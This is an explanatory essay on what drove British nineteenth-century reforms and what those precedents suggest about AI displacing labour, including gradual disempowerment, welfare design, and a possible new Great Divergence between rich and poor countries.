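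Three commissioners in London reorganised most of the country's parishes within about five years, and spending on poor relief fell from £6.3 million in 1834 to £4.0 million in 1837. Many northern towns resisted and kept paying relief to people at home.

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* finds that all major British towns also founded professional police forces within a few years of the 1832 reform, which cost more than any new civil service the towns had taken on before. Redistribution and public health services took decades longer. The other reforms were therefore slow partly by choice. The new voters of 1832 owned or rented property worth at least £10 a year and paid the local taxes that funded poor relief, so they gained from lower spending on the poor and better protection of property.

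### Fear of revolt

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich gave poorer people the vote to prevent a revolution. The rich could have offered money instead, but the poor knew the payments might stop once the danger had passed.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich respond to a frequent threat of revolt by paying the poor, but give them the vote if the threat is rare. Suppose the rich can afford to pay each poor family up to £10 a year, and a successful revolt would be worth £5 a year to the family. If the poor are able to revolt in nine years out of ten, they can expect payments of about £9 a year on average, which is enough to prevent a revolt. If they are able to revolt in only one year out of ten, they can expect about £1, so they will revolt when they get the chance unless the rich give them the vote, which lets them set taxes every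 year. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state before it became a democracy.

The best evidence for the theory comes from the election of spring 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, counted the Swing riots of 1830–31 within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Support shifted further towards pro-reform candidates where there had been more riots. The riots account for about half of the reformers' gains in the simplest estimate, and for all of them when other methods are used. The number of riots near a constituency does not predict its result in the 1830 election, which was held before most of the riots broke out, so the affected places were probably not just more radical to begin with.

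But the farm labourers who rioted did not get the vote in 1832. The leaders of the Whigs, the party that passed the reform, had also wanted a limited version long before the riots. In a related paper, Aidt and Franck find that violence affected the election but not how members of Parliament voted on the bill. They find that meetings, demonstrations and petitions did influence those votes.

Acemoglu and Robinson also quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said he wanted "to prevent the necessity for revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a complete change of the electoral system, including votes for all men, rather than an uprising. The rest of the speech supports Osborne's reading, though Grey also said that restoring public confidence in Parliament was essential to the country's safety.

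The threat of revolt explains the later dates less well. The Chartists, a mass movement of working people, demanded the vote for all men from 1838. In 1848 the government met their last great demonstration with troops, police and tens of thousands of volunteer constables, and conceded nothing. The next reform came in 1867, after a recession and a riot in Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. A threat of revolt therefore produces reform only if repression is difficult or expensive.

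Extending the vote did not bring much redistribution for a long time either. Acemoglu and Robinson report that taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, but that period includes the First World War, which would have raised taxes under almost any government.

### Employers who wanted schools

*Das Human-Kapital* (Galor and Moav, 2006) offers a more cooperative explanation, at least for schooling. As factories became more complicated, machines earned more for their owners when the workers had some education. But an employer who paid for a worker's schooling could lose that worker to a competitor, so employers wanted the government to pay. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who set up schools would be doing it for others' benefit.

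This theory explains why schooling came late. In 1841 only 5 percent of male workers and 2 percent of female workers had jobs that strictly required them to read. British manufacturers won most of the prizes at the London exhibition of 1851 but led in only 10 of 90 classes at the Paris Exhibition of 1867, and many of them blamed poor technical education. Parliament passed its first national law on elementary schools in 1870. In 1902, members of Parliament from counties whose industries used more skilled workers were more likely to vote for public secondary schools.

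The timing of the first school law fits both this explanation and one based on voting rights, because Parliament gave many urban working men the vote in 1867. Politicians at the time said that the new voters needed an education. School attendance was also already rising, from 11 percent of children aged 5 to 14 in 1855 to 25 percent in 1870. The 1902 vote is better evidence because members of the same Parliament can be compared.

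Employers' need for skilled workers explains few of the reforms outside schooling. Many mill owners opposed limits on working hours, and pensions for people over 70 do not raise factory output.

### Strikes, and people who could not strike

Workers who are hard to replace can also win concessions by stopping work, an explanation that fits the later reforms best. Trade unions gained secure legal status in the 1870s, after wages had begun to rise with output, and their membership grew from under one million in the late 1880s to about four million by 1914. Between 1906 and 1911, Parliament introduced pensions, protection from lawsuits over strikes, and national insurance against sickness and unemployment. But many urban working men could vote by then, so the power to strike was only one of the pressures on Parliament.

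Strikes explain the early Factory Acts much less well, because those laws protected children, who had neither votes nor unions. UK Parliament's account credits official reports detailing the abuse of children, some sympathetic manufacturers, and a humanitarian campaign led by the MPs Anthony Ashley-Cooper and Michael Sadler. Campaigners compared the treatment of mill workers with slavery. Some landowners also enjoyed voting against mill owners, and they lost nothing by protecting children.

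No single theory explains all six reforms. Fear of revolt most convincingly explains the 1832 Reform Act, employers' need for skilled workers explains schooling, and workers' power to strike explains the reforms of the decade before the First World War. The Factory Acts show that people without power sometimes got help, but late and in small amounts.

### If nobody needs the workers

These theories suggest a serious difference between the Industrial Revolution and AI that could replace nearly all labour. The argument has three premises:

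1. British governments and employers made concessions mainly because they needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, or feared them as rebels.
2. AI would remove most of that need and could make revolts easier to stop.
3. No other pressure would be strong enough to take its place.

If all three are true, governments would have less reason to help people who lose their income or to keep existing protections.

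Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguish between explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the influence people have because economies and states cannot function without them. AI would weaken this influence first. Unions would lose leverage because employers could use AI instead of workers, and an automated police force or army would contain fewer people who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of economic power to weaken voting too, as companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

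The change could happen through the tax system without anyone planning it. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and income from property at 20 percent, and labour receives 53 percent of national income. Wage taxes then provide 63 percent of its revenue. If output doubles and labour's share falls to 20 percent, revenue rises by 74 percent, but wage taxes provide only 27 percent of it. The government could easily afford to support people who lost their jobs, but it would depend much less on workers for revenue.

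Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can become less responsive to their citizens because they do not need to tax them. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one while taxing oil heavily, which suggests that institutions that predate the money can survive it. But Norway still needs its people to do most of its work, so it does not fully test the argument.

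The first premise is roughly right for Britain, except for the early Factory Acts. The role of soldiers also supports it, since Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. The second premise depends on how completely AI replaces labour. If firms still need people for some essential tasks, those people could keep considerable power to strike, though everyone else might have little.

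### What governments already have

The third premise is the weakest, because rich countries would not start from Britain's position in 1800. They already have elections, income taxes and welfare states. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is valuable because it outlasts the threat that produced it, and their model assumes that nobody can take it away. That is usually true in established democracies, but France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850.

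Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that hardly resists. He expects AI to provoke organised opposition, perhaps before it has replaced many people, because people also react to changes they expect. He points out that many of the workers at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Different institutions could also lead to different outcomes, and he thinks the European Union's social protection may cushion job losses.

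Well-organised workers can still be easy to replace, however. Jedlička mentions the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The studios had to negotiate partly because they could not yet make their programmes without writers. If AI could write the scripts, a similar strike would put much less pressure on them. Workers therefore have the best chance of winning lasting protection while employers still need them.

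Existing welfare states may also be poorly suited to the new problem. Korinek notes that pensions, unemployment benefits and, in many countries, health insurance depend on having had a job. Someone who never finds a first job may qualify for little. Governments would need to pay benefits that do not depend on past work and raise more of their revenue from capital or consumption.

### Who uses the precedent now

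Pope Leo XIV has drawn the comparison most prominently. Soon after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII addressed the first great industrial revolution in the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891). He said that AI was part of another industrial revolution. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI.

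The encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended private property, workers' associations and a wage that a worker could live on. It came 58 years after the first British factory inspectors, so it is a precedent for a wise but late response. It also argued that workers and owners should cooperate because capital and labour need each other. AI that replaced workers would undermine the claim that capital needs labour. The encyclical's argument that employers must respect workers' dignity does not depend on anyone needing their work.

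In *从工业革命历史看人工智能冲击与制度回应*, the Peking University economist Yan Se (2026) draws on past industrial revolutions to urge governments to act now on AI. Yan cites British factory and voting reform, German social insurance and the spread of American high schools, and argues that adjustment took generations because displaced workers often could not move into the new jobs. He also counts the reform of British poor relief among the measures that reduced conflict between workers and owners, though this is hard to reconcile with the workhouses of 1834.

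Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI is named after the city most associated with cotton mills, but the announcement does not mention the Industrial Revolution. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, proposes an international agreement to keep AI under human control, inform the public about its risks, let independent experts check developers, and make sure that AI does good. It does not address wages or bargaining power. The independent checks would address the weak enforcement of the 1802 Act if the experts can get into the companies and someone can punish those that break the rules.

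### Can institutions move faster now?

In Britain, the delay between passing a law and enforcing it fell from 31 years for factory labour to 18 for public health, 10 for schooling and one for pensions. Factory inspectors had to build a new service, but by 1909 the government could pay pensions through post offices and use existing tax officers to check who qualified.

Governments today have far more to build on than those of the early nineteenth century. Kishtainy argues that they have tools for influencing technology that did not exist then, if they have the political will to use them. In March 2020 the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers whom firms could not employ during the pandemic. Employers could claim the money just a month later because the tax authority already had their payroll records. The scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs.

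The pandemic was sudden, though, and nearly everyone expected the scheme to be temporary. Job losses from AI could be gradual and their cause disputed, as happened with the hand spinners, and support might have to be permanent. The longest British delays also came before the first effective law, while people argued about whether the government should act at all, and better administration does little to shorten that argument.

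Governments could have little time to adjust. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years, often less than the time between two British general elections. Governments could prepare by passing laws now that take effect automatically, such as a payment to every adult that begins if labour's share of national income falls below a set level. A later parliament could repeal such a law, but it would have to take the payment away from voters openly, which is usually harder than not introducing one.

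## Why some countries industrialised first and what that suggests for AI

Industrialisation took decades to raise British workers' pay, and it took much longer to reach most other countries. Historians call the income gap that opened between north-western Europe and Asia the Great Divergence, a name that Kenneth Pomeranz's 2000 book popularised. The White House and the United Nations have now published work on whether AI will cause another.

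### How large the gap was and when it opened

*The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020) surveys estimates of income per person that economic historians have built from tax, church and trading-company records. The table gives some of these estimates in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. A society needs at least about $400 per person a year to survive.

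| Income per person | 1600 | 1700 | 1750 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (England only in 1600) | 1,123 | 1,563 | 1,710 | 2,997 |
| China | 865 | 1,103 | 727 | 600 |
| India | 682 | 622 | 573 | 556 |
| Japan | 605 | 597 | 622 | 777 |

Britain was 1.3 times as rich as China in 1600 and five times as rich in 1850. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta (2015) find in *India and the great divergence* that Indian income fell from over 60 percent of the British level in 1600 to less than 15 percent by 1871.

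Comparing Britain with the whole of China is slightly unfair, because in 1600 China had 160 million people and Great Britain about 4 million. A better comparison is with China's richest region, the Yangzi delta, where income in the 1820s was about 75 percent above the Chinese average and about half the Dutch level. Broadberry assumes that the richest region had the same lead over the average in earlier centuries, and concludes that Europe pulled clearly ahead only after 1700. The assumption is a weak point, but Pomeranz, who originally dated the divergence to after 1800, now also places it in the eighteenth century. Broadberry, Guan and Li keep the date of about 1700 in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, after correcting errors that Peter Solar had found in the figures for government spending.

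Falling income per person in China also widened the gap with Britain. It accounts for nearly half of the change in the ratio of British to Chinese income from 1700 to 1850, or about a quarter of the change from 1600 to 1850. China's population grew much faster than its farmland and harvests, so this part of the divergence was Malthusian and had little to do with British machines.

According to newer estimates, Britain was already more than three times as rich as China by 1800. The Industrial Revolution therefore widened an existing gap, which makes it a poor example of a technology dividing countries that started out equal. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) instead describes almost no income gap between regions in 1800.

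### Why Britain led

Most explanations for the gap between early industrialisers and other countries are also explanations for the Industrial Revolution itself, such as coal, colonies, Parliament and high wages. The gap opened before 1830, which counts against steam power as the original cause, since steam had done little for productivity by then.

Broadberry instead emphasises that Britain and the Netherlands became better at avoiding long declines. Suppose two countries both grow 2 percent in every good year, and good and bad years alternate. If the first shrinks by 2 percent in each bad year and the second by only 1 percent, after a century the first is slightly poorer than when it began and the second is 63 percent richer. This account describes how the gap arose, but not why the declines became milder.

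Wealth alone was not enough for a country to industrialise first. The Dutch were about 50% richer than the British in 1700, but their incomes had barely risen by 1850. They had plenty of capital and commercial skill but little coal. A country that leads in wealth or investment when a new technology arrives may therefore gain less from it than a poorer rival.

### How the followers caught up

Britain tried to keep its lead by banning skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Designs still got out, because people could carry them in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and helped build a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island the next year. The United States eventually overtook Britain in income per person, though researchers cited by Our World in Data disagree about whether this happened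 by the 1870s or in the early twentieth century.

Allen argues that the countries that successfully followed Britain used much the same policies. They built railways and removed internal tolls to create a national market, taxed imports to protect new industries, set up banks that lent to industry, and sent most children to school. Germany and the United States did all four, but Japan could not set high tariffs because treaties with Western powers kept them at around 5 percent for most of the late nineteenth century. Its government instead founded model factories and hired foreign engineers, and Japanese firms rebuilt European machines to use more labour and less metal, which was expensive.

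Japan started from about a quarter of Britain's income and still caught up. Broadberry points out that Japan was more developed before the political revolution of 1868 than historians used to think, and that its income had been rising while China's and India's fell. Even so, Japan did not match British income until around 1980.

India had fewer of these options. Its colonial government kept tariffs low, partly to suit Lancashire's exporters, and most children did not go to school. Low wages also made machines less profitable, as Allen's theory implies. Indian investors built modern cotton mills from the 1850s, so the country could get the technology, but it lacked the other conditions that made industry spread.

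### The White House's comparison

In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, applied the comparison to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The paper contains little history. It attributes the original divergence to the Industrial Revolution, citing only Pomeranz's 2000 book, whose dates he has since revised, and does not discuss why some follower countries caught up. Most of it compares countries today on AI investment, performance and adoption, ranking the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third.

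The American lead is clearest in investment. US companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out spending by the Chinese state, which was expected to put about $56 billion into AI in 2025. The paper also puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at 74 percent, but the underlying data cover only about 10 to 20 percent of that capacity.

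The lead in performance is much smaller. The United States had built 154 of the world's 331 large AI systems by 2024. Only seven countries had a model among the top 200, but the one furthest behind, Israel, trailed the American frontier by only 11 months. Use is spread even more widely. Americans accounted for 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries accounted for about half of all generative AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there have no electricity.

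The paper's growth estimates are too small to produce another Great Divergence. Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise GDP by about 1 percent after ten years, Goldman Sachs estimates 7 percent, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimate 20 to 45 percent. If AI raised only American output, by 7 percent, America's relative income would rise by 7 percent. Britain's income relative to China's grew 3.5-fold between 1700 and 1850 because Britain grew less than one percentage point a year faster for 150 years. To match that change within a decade, America would have to grow about 13 percentage points a year faster than other countries.

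The paper includes one far higher estimate, Hanson's 2001 calculation that machines able to do all human work could make the economy grow by 45 percent a year. The Council largely excludes this kind of AI from its analysis, although it is the kind for which the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is strongest.

The paper also argues for the Trump administration's policies, including tax cuts, faster permits for data centres and deregulation, which the Council estimates could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to yearly growth for two decades. The investment and computing figures come mostly from outside researchers and are easier to trust than the Council's estimates of the effects of its own government's policies. The paper's weakest evidence is that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7. The two groups differ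 in many ways besides AI, so the gap could have other causes.

### The view from poorer countries

UNDP focuses on the countries that might fall behind. It describes a capability gap (rich countries are better able to use AI) and a vulnerability gap (poorer countries are less able to cope with the damage AI causes). About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline. Roughly three-quarters of people in towns and cities, and more than four-fifths of those in the countryside, cannot do simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

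UNDP reports that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. Most of the world's people live in those countries, so this share alone doesn't show convergence. In some rich economies two in three people use AI, compared with close to 5 percent in many low-income countries. As with earlier technologies, how intensively people use AI may matter more than when it first arrives.

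The vulnerability gap is harder to judge. In his slides *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP's regional chief economist Schellekens (2025) warns that workers in Viet Nam and the Philippines could lose jobs while their governments lack the money to support them. The slides also show that AI affects office work most and manual work hardly at all. A country where most people farm therefore has less to gain from today's AI than a rich one, but also fewer jobs to lose. Middle-income countries with many office workers and small public budgets look more exposed than the poorest countries.

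UNDP's evidence is about how unequal countries already are, which gives good reason to expect uneven gains but little basis for estimating their size. Poor countries could also benefit most where AI supplies something they lack. For example, an AI system that screens for disease adds more in a district with no doctor than in one with twenty.

### Why faster spread may not prevent a gap

AI spreads between countries much faster than factories did. Developers anywhere can download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and the best are only some months behind the strongest closed models. Running models at scale still takes chips and reliable electricity. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet almost all Chinese models have been trained on American hardware. These controls resemble Britain's ban on exporting machinery, but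 a chip factory is much harder to copy from memory than a spinning mill was.

Even short delays matter if growth is fast enough. Suppose a follower goes through the same growth as the leader, only later. The table shows how many times as rich the leader is.

| Leader's yearly growth | Follower 1 year behind | 5 years behind | 20 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.5 |
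| 10% | 1.10 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 1.30 | 3.7 | 190 |

At 30 percent annual growth, a country five years behind the leader would face a larger gap than the one between Britain and China in 1800. At the 5 percent growth that Moll and Imas consider plausible, the leader would be only 1.3 times as rich as that country. So the risk of a new divergence depends at least as much on how much growth accelerates as on how quickly AI spreads.

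Foreign ownership of AI could widen the gap further. Suppose a firm in Kenya pays a foreign company $100 for AI that replaces $150 of local wages. The firm gains $50 and its workers lose $150, so the country is $100 poorer unless those workers produce at least $100 worth of something else. If the AI company were Kenyan, most of the $100 might stay in the country. A Japanese mill owner who bought English spinning machines paid for them once and then owned them, whereas most firms rent AI by the month. Competition from open-weight models helps by holding down the rent.

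### Countries that export cheap labour

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could make some countries poorer in absolute terms. In their simplest model, a poor country owns no capital and lives by exporting goods made with cheap labour. World output per worker is k^α, where k is capital per worker and α is capital's share of income, so a worker earns

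wage = (1 − α) × k^α

Automation raises α, capital's share of income. Suppose α rises from 0.35 to 0.5 and k, the amount of capital per worker, is 2, in units that make the old and new methods equally productive when k is 1. World output then rises by 11 percent, but the wage falls by 15 percent, and so does the income of a country that has only labour to sell. If k were 10, output would grow enough to raise the wage by 9 percent. Such a country therefore loses only if capital per worker is below a certain level.

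This is a short-run result. Higher returns encourage people to invest more, and Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers normally end up better off if capital and labour are the only inputs. Workers can lose permanently if natural resources are scarce, or if skilled workers take the gains.

India is the closest historical case. It had exported cotton cloth for centuries, but in the first three decades of the nineteenth century British machine-made yarn and cloth were taking over its markets. Broadberry and co-authors find that India's industrial output fell slightly in that period. But more than four-fifths of the fall in Indian income per person between 1600 and 1850 came before 1750, when nobody had a successful spinning machine. Machines ruined many Indian spinners without lowering average income much. The greater harm may have been the loss of an industry that could have helped the country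 grow.

Korinek and Stiglitz worry that automation could stop poorer countries from industrialising the way South Korea did. In the 1960s, advisers told South Korea to specialise in rice, which it was then relatively good at producing. It chose manufacturing instead, starting with simple goods made by cheap labour and moving on to more complex ones. Exports gave it jobs, foreign currency and tax revenue while its firms learned. If automated factories in rich countries can make the simple goods for less, poorer countries could not start this way.

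Robots have improved more slowly than AI software, and shirts are still sewn mostly by hand, so the claim that growth based only on labour-intensive manufacturing will no longer be available is too strong for now. Exports of office work are at greater risk. Suppose a call-centre worker costs $25 an hour in the United States and $4 in the Philippines, and an AI system that does the job equally well costs $6. American firms would replace their own staff but keep their Philippine contractors. Once the AI cost $3, they would drop the contractors too. These exports could grow until shortly before they collapsed, as hand weaving did.

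The effects also depend on whether a country's workforce is growing or shrinking. China's is shrinking, so retirements can offset some of the job losses, while many African countries need to create millions of jobs for young people just to keep employment rates steady.

Voters can tax those who gain from AI within their own country and compensate those who lose, but a call-centre worker in Manila cannot vote for a tax on a company in California, and no world government can collect one. Korinek and Stiglitz propose international tax rules that would let countries tax digital companies on sales within their borders. UNDP suggests that neighbouring countries share computing centres and build models for local languages, and that the poorest countries start with AI tools that work offline or on basic phones. It warns against repeating One Laptop per Child, which delivered computers to schools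 without enough trained teachers or reliable internet, so many of the computers went unused.
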